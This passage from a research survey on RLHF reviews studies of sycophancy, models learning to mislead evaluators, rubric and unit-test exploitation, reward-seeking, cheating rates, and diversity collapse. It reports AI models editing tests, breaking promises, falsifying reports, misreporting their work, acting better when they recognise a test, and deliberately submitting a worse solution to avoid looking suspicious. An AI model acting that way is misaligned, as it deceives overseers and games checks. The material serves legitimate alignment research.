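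"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested how the reward model used in training Claude 2 scored replies to common misconceptions. The reward model scored a reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a fuller, more helpful correction above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. People made the same kind of mistake, though less often.

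Selecting answers with this reward model produced more sycophancy than selecting with a version that the researchers had prompted to favour the truth. But as the researchers optimised more strongly, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The language model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so reward training can't be the only source.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. People who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Training a model on such ratings would therefore reward behaviour that left users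 worse off.

OpenAI met this problem in a released product. It updated GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Offline evaluations and trials with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide the release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead.

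The episode is only suggestive evidence about causes, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data. It published no run in which it removed only the user ratings.

A 2026 analysis by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, gives the condition under which training increases agreement. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's answers that endorse the belief in the user's prompt. The rule that governs true quality under the KL-penalised objective, applied to agreement instead, becomes

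$$\frac{dp}{d(1/\beta)} = p\,(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{other}}\big),$$

where $\bar r_{\text{agree}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{other}}$ are the average scores of answers that endorse the belief and answers that don't. Agreement rises whenever the average endorsement outscores the average alternative. It can rise at first even if the highest-scoring answer of all is an honest correction, because good corrections may be rare among the alternatives. Such gaps were common in their experiments, and the policy's behaviour shifted in every configuration they tried. The formula also accounts for Sharma and colleagues' mixed results, since the gap can be positive for one kind of sycophancy and negative for another.

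### Answers that persuade without being right

An attentive reader can at least notice length and flattery. More worryingly, training on human approval may also produce errors that readers miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, and APPS, a set of programming problems. Both have known answers, so the researchers could check people's verdicts against them.

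In one study, researchers trained small language models with RLHF, then gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. On QuALITY, the model argued for its answer with evidence from a passage too long to read in that time. On APPS, evaluators could test the model's program on their own inputs. The training reward for APPS came from a few of the simplest tests, to imitate a hurried check.

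After RLHF, people approved more of the models' answers, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right (the false positive rate) rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY, which asks questions about passages, and by 18.3 points on APPS, a programming benchmark. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and sometimes invented or cherry-picked evidence. Their programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the kinds of checks people ran while failing the full tests.

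This experiment is the most direct evidence that optimising for approval can make human evaluation less reliable. Nobody asked the models to mislead, and they need not have intended to, since training would favour convincing errors because they earned more reward than unconvincing ones. The size of the effect depends on the time limit. An evaluator with a whole afternoon and the full passage would catch many of the errors, but developers who collect hundreds of thousands of judgements can't allow that much time for each one.

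Reward models also tend to give higher scores to confidently worded answers, which could help a wrong answer pass.

### Rubrics in place of a preference model

All these shortcuts exploit a learned model of overall preference, so one alternative is to specify what a good answer contains. A rubric does this with a list of weighted criteria for a particular prompt. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models such a judge's score as true quality plus noise plus biases, for example towards long or sycophantic answers. Training can raise the bias term, just as it does with a preference model.

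In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues distinguished two ways that rubric-based rewards can fail. The judge may credit an answer with meeting a criterion when it doesn't, or the rubric may leave out something important. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions. One judge supplied the reward, and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers against the same rubrics.

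Every 25 training steps, the researchers checked the training judge for errors by calculating the share of its newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
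| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Increases in the share of new credits that the panel rejected are better evidence of reward hacking than the size of the share. A judge that made random mistakes would also give credits that the panel rejected, even if the policy never learned to exploit the judge. But with the weak judge, the share rose during training, and the panel's reward levelled off while the training reward kept rising. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, that policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

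Most of the wrong credits had ordinary causes. In 36% of them, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some. In 35%, the judge credited content that the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted something on the right topic that missed the specific point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these exploitable errors as the strong one, in almost the same proportions.

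The rubric itself was harder to fix. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the stronger judge and had the panel of three models compare its answers with the starting model's. With the rubric, the panel favoured the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without it, the panel favoured the starting model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

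The likely explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that an answer could meet by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, while less than 9% was on avoiding faults. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for inclusions and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for avoiding faults. With those weights, the reward goes up by about 13 points out of 100 even though the answers get no better at avoiding faults. The policy's answers also grew much longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

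So length again became a shortcut, this time without any preference model. Mahmoud and colleagues inferred the role of the missing penalties from correlations. They didn't rerun training with different weights, and they trained each configuration only once. Another limitation is that the panel consists of language models. But AI judges usually err in favour of long answers, so that bias can't explain why this panel preferred the shorter ones.

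### Exploiting tests

Programs that check answers don't favor long or flattering responses, but a policy can still exploit what they fail to check. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks and rewarded them whenever the unit tests passed. Both models learned to edit the test files. This happened without any human bias or learned reward model, because the reward depended only on whether the tests passed, and editing a test can be easier than solving the problem.

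*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studies tasks in which a model sees labelled examples and has to state the rule behind them. Suppose the numbers 2, 4 and 8 are labelled "yes" and 3 and 7 are labelled "no". A model could answer "even numbers are yes", or it could list the five labels. Both answers pass if the checker tests only whether each example gets the right label. Models trained with verifiable rewards systematically listed the labels instead of finding the rule.

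Verifiable rewards remove the errors that come from imitating people's preferences, but a model can still pass a check without doing the task. How easily it can do this depends on the check. The model has little room to cheat when its final number is compared with a known solution, but a lot of room when it can edit the tests used to grade it.

### Whether a model comes to aim at the reward

A model that edits test files may have learned only a narrow trick, such as marking difficult tests as "skip". It may instead have learned a general tendency to identify whatever is grading it and do whatever that grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what developers intend, they can't tell from the model's behavior which of the two it has learned.

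Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI devised a way to separate them. The method of Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, is to change a model's beliefs about the grader and see whether its behaviour follows. They fine-tune one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader likes one style of code and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, likes the opposite style. A second copy gets documents with the two preferences swapped. If $R$ is how often a copy uses style $f$, the measure of reward-seeking is the gap

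$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{other party doesn't}) - R(\text{other party wants } f,\ \text{grader doesn't}).$$

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the second party's. The documents need to describe both parties because, in early trials with documents about only one, models generalised that party's preference to everyone else. A model that wrote what the grader liked might therefore have been trying to please the user. Fine-tuning also keeps the grader's preference out of the prompt, where a capable model may recognise that it is being tested and respond to that instead.

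Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a different target: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in most cases. The exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attributed this to weak training of that version and to the original model's existing tendency to favour the grader.

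They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from the reinforcement-learning run that OpenAI used to improve o3's abilities, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the gap changed little. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two.

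Their most striking test, which concerns honesty, requires the model to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, though it can finish its coding task only by using that tool. One set of documents describes a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who insist on honesty. The other describes a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who insist on finishing the task. The last two columns are calculated from the reported rates.

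| Checkpoint | Breaks promise: grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint sometimes noted in its written reasoning that the leadership wanted honesty, but decided to break the promise because graders usually reward doing so. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

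The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it had seen any documents, so we shouldn't conclude that the documents taught it to lie. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty nearly eliminated the broken promises. This is in some ways encouraging, since the model could keep its word, but its honesty depended on what it believed would earn reward.

Redwood's test-editing models provided an independent check. On short Python tasks with one style choice, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to edit tests. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so training on one exploit seems to have made these models more responsive to graders in general, though by very different amounts.

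*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2 with published checkpoints from before and after training on verifiable rewards. The effect did not appear. This was a course project, but vigji published the code, the documents and all the outputs, which nobody outside OpenAI can do for o3.

The null result may have occurred because Olmo's training was too short or too varied to produce reward-seeking, or because its tasks had fewer exploitable flaws. The documents may also have failed to change the model's beliefs in a way that affected its code. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their own recipe many times before it worked, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the setup is poor. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from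 Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a 7B Olmo model did learn to reward hack during reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on synthetic documents, but as the "skip" example shows, a model can cheat without caring what its grader rewards.

The evidence so far is one positive result from a single production run and one failed replication. This suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader, but how often it does so is unknown. The o3 checkpoints also lacked the safety training that released models receive, so the 87% figure doesn't show how often released models break promises.

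### How often current models cheat

The most recent figures for released models come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table combines rates from Gray Swan's front page with others that Faisal reports.

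| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

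Some of the most capable models cheat the least, and rates of cheating have fallen steeply between generations from the same developer. Training capable models with reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to produce frequent cheating. This is evidence against a simple version of the claim that exploitation escalates with capability. The reason for the differences is unclear, because developers may have repaired their training tasks, penalised cheating directly or done something else.

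Small differences between models' scores are weak evidence that one model cheats more than another. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

The rate also depends heavily on the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, July 2026) examined 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts. Models looked up published solutions or read the answer from the testing system's own files. Without cheating, the average success rate would have been 26.1% instead of 41.5%. Earlier audits of similar tasks had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful attempts. Telling the models not to cheat, with explicit penalties, cut the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more when told this, and some of the remaining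 cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure.

A low score on one test also does not guarantee the same behaviour elsewhere. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found average cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on an unfinished benchmark of tempting shortcuts. The two models tie on Gray Swan's test. In one environment, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but the rate dropped to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made almost no difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). These are tentative results from a few days' work, and the large drop comes from one environment. If they hold up, tests that Fable 5.2 recognises will underestimate how often it cheats in ordinary use.

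In other runs, Fable 5.2 misreported its work. The numbers in its descriptions of solutions differed slightly from those in its code, but by enough to matter. Its account was so plausible that peralice at first thought the automatic graders that flagged these runs were wrong.

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, describe the same difficulty. According to Højmark and colleagues, the card for Claude Mythos Preview says that the model once gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable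 5, this kind of unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

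## How rewards and models fail on unfamiliar inputs

A reward model that overrates long answers does so on the kind of text it learned from. Other mistakes appear only on unfamiliar text, and they can arise at different points. The reward model may have to score answers unlike any in its comparisons. Training may push the policy to produce such answers. After training, users may send the policy prompts unlike those it trained on. The claim that RLHF makes models fragile conflates these problems, although the evidence for each is quite different.

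### Reward models on new subjects and rewritten text

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, then tested it on summaries of news articles. It picked the summary that people preferred 75.8% of the time on Reddit posts and 71.6% of the time on news. Annotators agreed with each other less about the news summaries, which lowers the best accuracy any model could reach and may explain this small drop.

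Much smaller changes to the input can reduce accuracy more. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) started from RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model has to score a good answer above a bad one. They rewrote its items in 28 ways that should leave the ranking unchanged, such as paraphrasing the text, adding typos or renaming the variables in a program. They then tested ten of the highest-ranked reward models on the rewritten items. Both large and small models lost accuracy, and some did worse than guessing. Of the seven models that output a score directly, the one that was most accurate on the original items was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 types of rewrite.

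In RewardBench's maths problems, every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and every wrong one puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. Part of its original score had come from recognising the box, so the benchmark had overstated how well the model judged mathematics.

They also trained two reward models of their own, one with ordinary training and one with an added penalty, $\alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$, for giving different scores to an answer $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$.

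| Part of the benchmark | Ordinary training, original text | Ordinary training, rewritten | With penalty, original text | With penalty, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Code and maths | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

These averages include some deliberately hostile edits, such as adding the comment "# bad" after each line of a correct program. Paraphrasing alone lowered the ordinary model's results by 5 to 12 percentage points. The paraphrase figure is probably the better guide for a user's everyday prompts, but the hostile edits matter more for reward training, because training in effect pushes the policy toward anything that raises the score.

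The penalty improved accuracy on rewritten text in three of the four categories but reduced it somewhat on the original text. It barely changed the drop in accuracy from paraphrasing in the harder chat questions and slightly increased the drop in code and maths. Most of the improvement was on rewrites that the model had never trained on. With best-of-64 sampling and a related fine-tuning method, an AI judge preferred the answers chosen with the penalised model in up to 59% of cases. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses the same benchmark to compare training methods on reward models built from Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5.

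The reward model's performance fell by about four points when the text changed from Reddit to news, and by more than twenty when two answer formats were swapped. A change of subject may be harmless if the features the model relies on still correlate with quality, but even a trivial edit can severely reduce performance if it removes one of those features.

### How training produces its own unfamiliar answers

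In those tests, researchers chose the unfamiliar text in advance, but during reward training the policy generates it. At first the policy's answers resemble the ones people compared, because both come from the same fine-tuned model. Each update makes high-scoring answers more common, and the policy drifts away from the compared answers. Where comparisons are sparse, the reward model makes larger errors, scoring some answers too high and others too low. These errors don't cancel out, because training selects the overrated answers. Wang and colleagues describe this as optimisation pushing the policy into regions where the evaluator had little training data.

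Suppose the fine-tuned model can give 1,000 different evasive replies, each so rare that it appears in only two comparisons. People reject such a reply 80% of the time. By chance, about 40 of the 1,000 will win both of their comparisons, and a reward model that fits the data closely will score those 40 highly. The other evasive replies mostly get low scores, so a test on ordinary answers would show few errors. A policy trained on those scores will learn to give the 40 highly scored replies more often.

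New comparisons help because the trained policy now often gives the replies that the reward model overrates. If developers sample new pairs from this policy, each of the 40 overrated replies might appear in 20 comparisons instead of two. A reply that people reject 80% of the time has only a 0.3% chance of winning at least half of 20 comparisons, so the refitted reward model would very probably lower its scores for all 40. Some of its other scores would still be untested, however. The policy would shift to the next most overrated replies, and developers would need another round of comparisons.

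Gao and colleagues' untested formula for repeated rounds implies that going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four.

In a related experiment on new prompts, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to write summaries and had an AI judge compare them with human-written ones. For artificial comparisons, they had a larger "teacher" model write summaries and treated these as better than the originals. After DPO on comparisons about Reddit posts, the model won 62.9% of the time on news articles. After DPO on comparisons about news articles, from the same teacher, it won 78.5%, and a tenth of those comparisons was enough to reach 77.1%. The source of the comparisons therefore mattered more than their number. This makes it plausible that a modest number of fresh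 comparisons could help considerably, although here the prompts changed and no policy had been exploiting the reward model.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove that with a linear reward model and $n$ training examples, the policy's generalisation error is at most a multiple of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times the data halves the bound. The proof requires the data to cover the relevant features, and a drifting policy is likely to break this condition.

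Collecting new comparisons fixes sparse data, but it can correct only the errors that annotators notice. If the policy has learned to write wrong answers that persuade a hurried reader, as in the experiments on long passages and programs, another round of judgements will reinforce those answers.

### Finished models on new prompts

The evidence on models that have finished training is more favorable to RLHF. Kirk and colleagues compared three ways of using a 7B model from Meta: supervised fine-tuning alone, best-of-16 sampling with a reward model, and full RLHF with PPO. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answer to a reference answer. All three were trained on Reddit posts and did worse on news articles, by similar amounts. RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on both, and best-of-16 beat RLHF.

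Best-of-16 lost no more than the fine-tuned model it sampled from, so Kirk and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model caused the whole drop. If the reward model had also got worse, best-of-16 should have lost more than the fine-tuned model did.

The instruction-following experiments used models from the AlpacaFarm project. Models trained with RLHF and those trained with supervised fine-tuning lost about the same amount of performance on instructions drawn from other datasets. The hardest test used prompts that chained several instructions together, and there the RLHF models lost much less. They also had the higher win rate on every set of unfamiliar prompts.

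Karouzos and colleagues repeated the Reddit-to-news test with newer models and more methods, including group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each according to how far it scores above or below the group's average. These are the win rates for Llama-3.1-8B when all the training used Reddit data.

| Training | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
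|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |

On news articles, DPO performs about as well as GRPO and PPO, and all three beat supervised fine-tuning by more than 20 points. DPO looks the most fragile when judged by the gap between Reddit and news scores, but its gap is large because it does so well on Reddit. PPO's gap is negative partly because training made the model worse on Reddit posts, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to forgetting and to PPO's instability. A small gap can mean that a model generalises well or that it learned little, so the gap should be reported with the scores behind it.

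A model can also keep a high win rate without adapting its style to a new forum. Models trained on answers from an engineering forum seemed to do just as well on cooking questions, but they explained roast turkey in terms of fat, smoke and fire risk. When Karouzos and colleagues told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style for the forum, the DPO model's win rate fell from 61.5% to 57.6%. The fine-tuned model's win rate fell almost as much, from 60.1% to 57.1%, so preference training was not the main source of the problem.

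Safety training transferred poorly, though not always because the topic changed. When GRPO used a reward model trained on comparisons about cybercrime, 39.5% of the resulting answers to prompts about violence passed a moderation filter. Only 43.9% passed on cybercrime itself, so the training had mostly failed even on its own topic. In another case, fine-tuning on the teacher's answers about violence brought Olmo 3's pass rate on violence prompts to 95.6%, but DPO on the same material then cut it to 63.1%. Two other preference methods kept the rate above 95%.

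In these experiments, RLHF usually gave better answers on unfamiliar prompts than supervised fine-tuning did, which contradicts the general claim that RLHF makes models fragile. Some methods can still damage specific behaviours, as DPO did to Olmo's safety. The policies had at most 8 billion parameters, and AI judges supplied most of the scores, so the size of the advantage may be different for larger models or human readers.

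### Less varied answers

Kirk and colleagues did find one clear drawback of RLHF, a loss of variety. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much the summaries differed in wording, in meaning and in whether they contradicted each other. RLHF greatly reduced the differences in wording and meaning, but not the contradictions. Summaries of different posts also became more alike, though much less so. They saw no meaningful difference in variety in early tests on instruction following, perhaps because their measures suit short texts.

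Later work attributes much of the loss to earlier stages of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Ai2's Olmo 3 through its published checkpoints. The Think version learned from 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two teacher models. The Instruct version started from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint but used data from a wider range of sources. RL-Zero applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without fine-tuning or DPO. The table shows the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

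| Version | After fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Most of Think's loss of variety came before any training on preferences or rewards. RL-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning alone, lost little variety but also improved less. It answered 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems correctly, against 93% for Think, so some of the variety in its answers may come from mistakes.

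Karouzos and colleagues tested how much of the lost variety came from wrong answers by measuring variety among correct answers alone, on six tasks with checkable answers. On instructions with strict formatting rules, 83% of the loss remained, so the correct answers really had become less varied. On maths, 57% to 64% remained. On two programming benchmarks, 38% and less than 10% remained, so most of the lost variety had consisted of wrong programs.

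The narrowing matters most when a task has many good answers. When each model wrote 16 stories from one prompt, the base model produced the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories, and the final Think and Instruct models produced about 2.6. An AI judge still preferred the final models' stories more than 97% of the time. It compared stories one pair at a time, so it couldn't detect that the final models' stories resembled each other.

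Variety also helps when only one answer is right, because a developer can sample many solutions and take the most common answer. Two Olmo variants each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. The one whose correct solutions were twice as varied gained 15 points from majority voting, while the other gained 7.

### Competing explanations for the loss of variety

Narrow training examples explain much of the loss of variety in Olmo Think's answers. Hiding the model's reasoning step reduced accuracy but didn't restore variety, so the narrowing was not a side effect of reasoning before answering. The effect of narrow examples is even clearer in the summarisation experiments. The teacher model used a stock frame beginning "The article discusses" in 10.5% of its summaries. Models trained on its output used the frame in about 10% of theirs, compared with 0.2% for human writers.

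A second explanation is that the training objective itself favors uniform answers. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) traces the loss of diversity to the optimal policy under the KL penalty, in which small differences in score have an exponential effect on probability. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher, a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.001$ makes it $e^{100}$ times as likely. If the two score the same, the ratio of their probabilities never changes, so an equally good but rarer answer stays rarer. In an earlier example, the same amplification turned a 60% majority among annotators into a 98% majority in the policy. Researchers call the extreme version, in which minority preferences almost vanish, preference collapse.

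Raters may add to the effect by favouring text that sounds typical. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the reward adds a familiarity bonus of $\alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. The optimal policy then raises each reference probability to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$. If $\alpha = \beta$, an answer that was three times as likely as the other becomes nine times as likely.

A small experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues helps separate these causes. They used no raters and gave a 3B language model 1 point for replying either "1" or "2" in the right format, and 0 otherwise. In all but one of the ordinary training runs, the model ended up giving only one answer, usually "1", which the starting model already favoured.

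Collapse can therefore occur without raters' preferences causing it. The optimal policy doesn't fully explain it either. With equal rewards, that policy would keep "1" and "2" in their original ratio, but some runs settled on the less likely answer. Something about how training approaches the optimum must have contributed.

Plain gradient ascent shows one way in which this can happen. Give each possible reply its own adjustable number, or logit, $\theta_y$. If $J$ is the current average reward, the update is

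$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - J\big).$$

A common correct reply gains probability faster than a rare one during training, even though both earn 1 point. Suppose training has no KL penalty and the starting model replies "1" 30% of the time and "2" 10% of the time.

| Wrong replies | "1" | "2" | Ratio of "1" to "2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| 11% | 79% | 10% | 8 |
| 3% | 91% | 6% | 14 |
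| 1% | 95% | 4% | 24 |

If training continues, the share of "2" falls towards zero. A KL penalty would eventually restore the ratio of three, but a weak one acts slowly, and training may stop before then. Real training also estimates each update from small samples, so chance early on could make "2" dominate instead. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure towards a single answer to maximising average reward, and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that developers have to tune.

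*Beyond Mode Collapse* instead attributes collapse to the direction of the KL divergence. The usual "reverse" form averages over the policy's own answers, which supposedly makes the policy settle on the first good answer it finds. GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this. They kept the reverse form but added a bonus for correct answers that the starting model rarely gave, chosen so that the optimal policy would give all correct answers equally often. Many runs then produced "1" and "2" at nearly equal rates, so the reverse form doesn't make collapse inevitable. Because the bonus changes both the optimum and the path training takes towards it, the experiment doesn't show which of the two caused the original collapse.

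Two results from Kirk and colleagues also point to the training process. A stronger KL penalty reduced variety further, although it should have kept the policy closer to the more varied fine-tuned model. Best-of-16 sampling used the same reward model without updating the policy, and it didn't make summaries of different posts more alike, so the reward model's preferences alone can't have caused that effect in the trained policy.

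The rewards in the "1" or "2" experiment were correct for every reply, so a model can collapse onto one answer even when the reward model doesn't overrate bad answers. A score for one answer contains no information about what else the model might have said, so ordinary reward training does nothing to preserve a second good answer once the first is common. But collapse doesn't always happen in practice. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7B chat model on creative prompts with two standard algorithms, the average number of distinct kinds of answer went from 4.0 to between 3.9 and 4.0.

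## Changing the reward or the optimiser to limit reward hacking

Developers can try to limit reward hacking by improving the estimate of the reward, keeping several rewards separate, or limiting how the optimiser changes the policy to raise its score. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies against gold reward models, AI judges and benchmarks, and rarely against people's judgements.

### Lowering uncertain scores

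A reward model's score doesn't ordinarily reflect how much evidence supports it. Pessimistic methods lower the score when that evidence is weak. Training favours answers that the reward model overrates, so a high but uncertain score is probably too high.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several of these methods from one formula. They replace the single score with a probability distribution $p$ over the rewards an answer might deserve. The distribution could come from an ensemble, meaning several reward models that score the same answer. Training then uses

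$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big] = \min_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{Q}[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}.$$

The right-hand side describes a game in which an imagined adversary replaces $p$ with a more pessimistic distribution $Q$ but incurs a penalty of $\beta$ for every nat of divergence from $p$.

Suppose an ensemble has two members, which score an answer 1 and 3, and $\beta = 1$. The average of $e^{-1}$ and $e^{-3}$ is 0.209, and minus its logarithm is 1.57. In the game, the adversary raises the weight on the lower score from 50% to 88%. The expected reward falls to 1.24, and the divergence adds 0.33, which again gives 1.57. An answer that both members score 1.6 would rank higher than this one, although its average score is below this answer's average of 2.

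Expanding the formula gives

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \cdots,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\kappa_3$ a measure of skew. When $\beta$ is very large, only the mean survives. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the lowest score dominates the average of the exponentials and the result is the worst case. Keeping the first two terms gives the mean minus a variance penalty, which is exact if $p$ is a normal distribution. For the scores 1 and 3, the mean is 2 and the worst case is 1.

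| $\beta$ | Full formula | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.14 | −0.50 |

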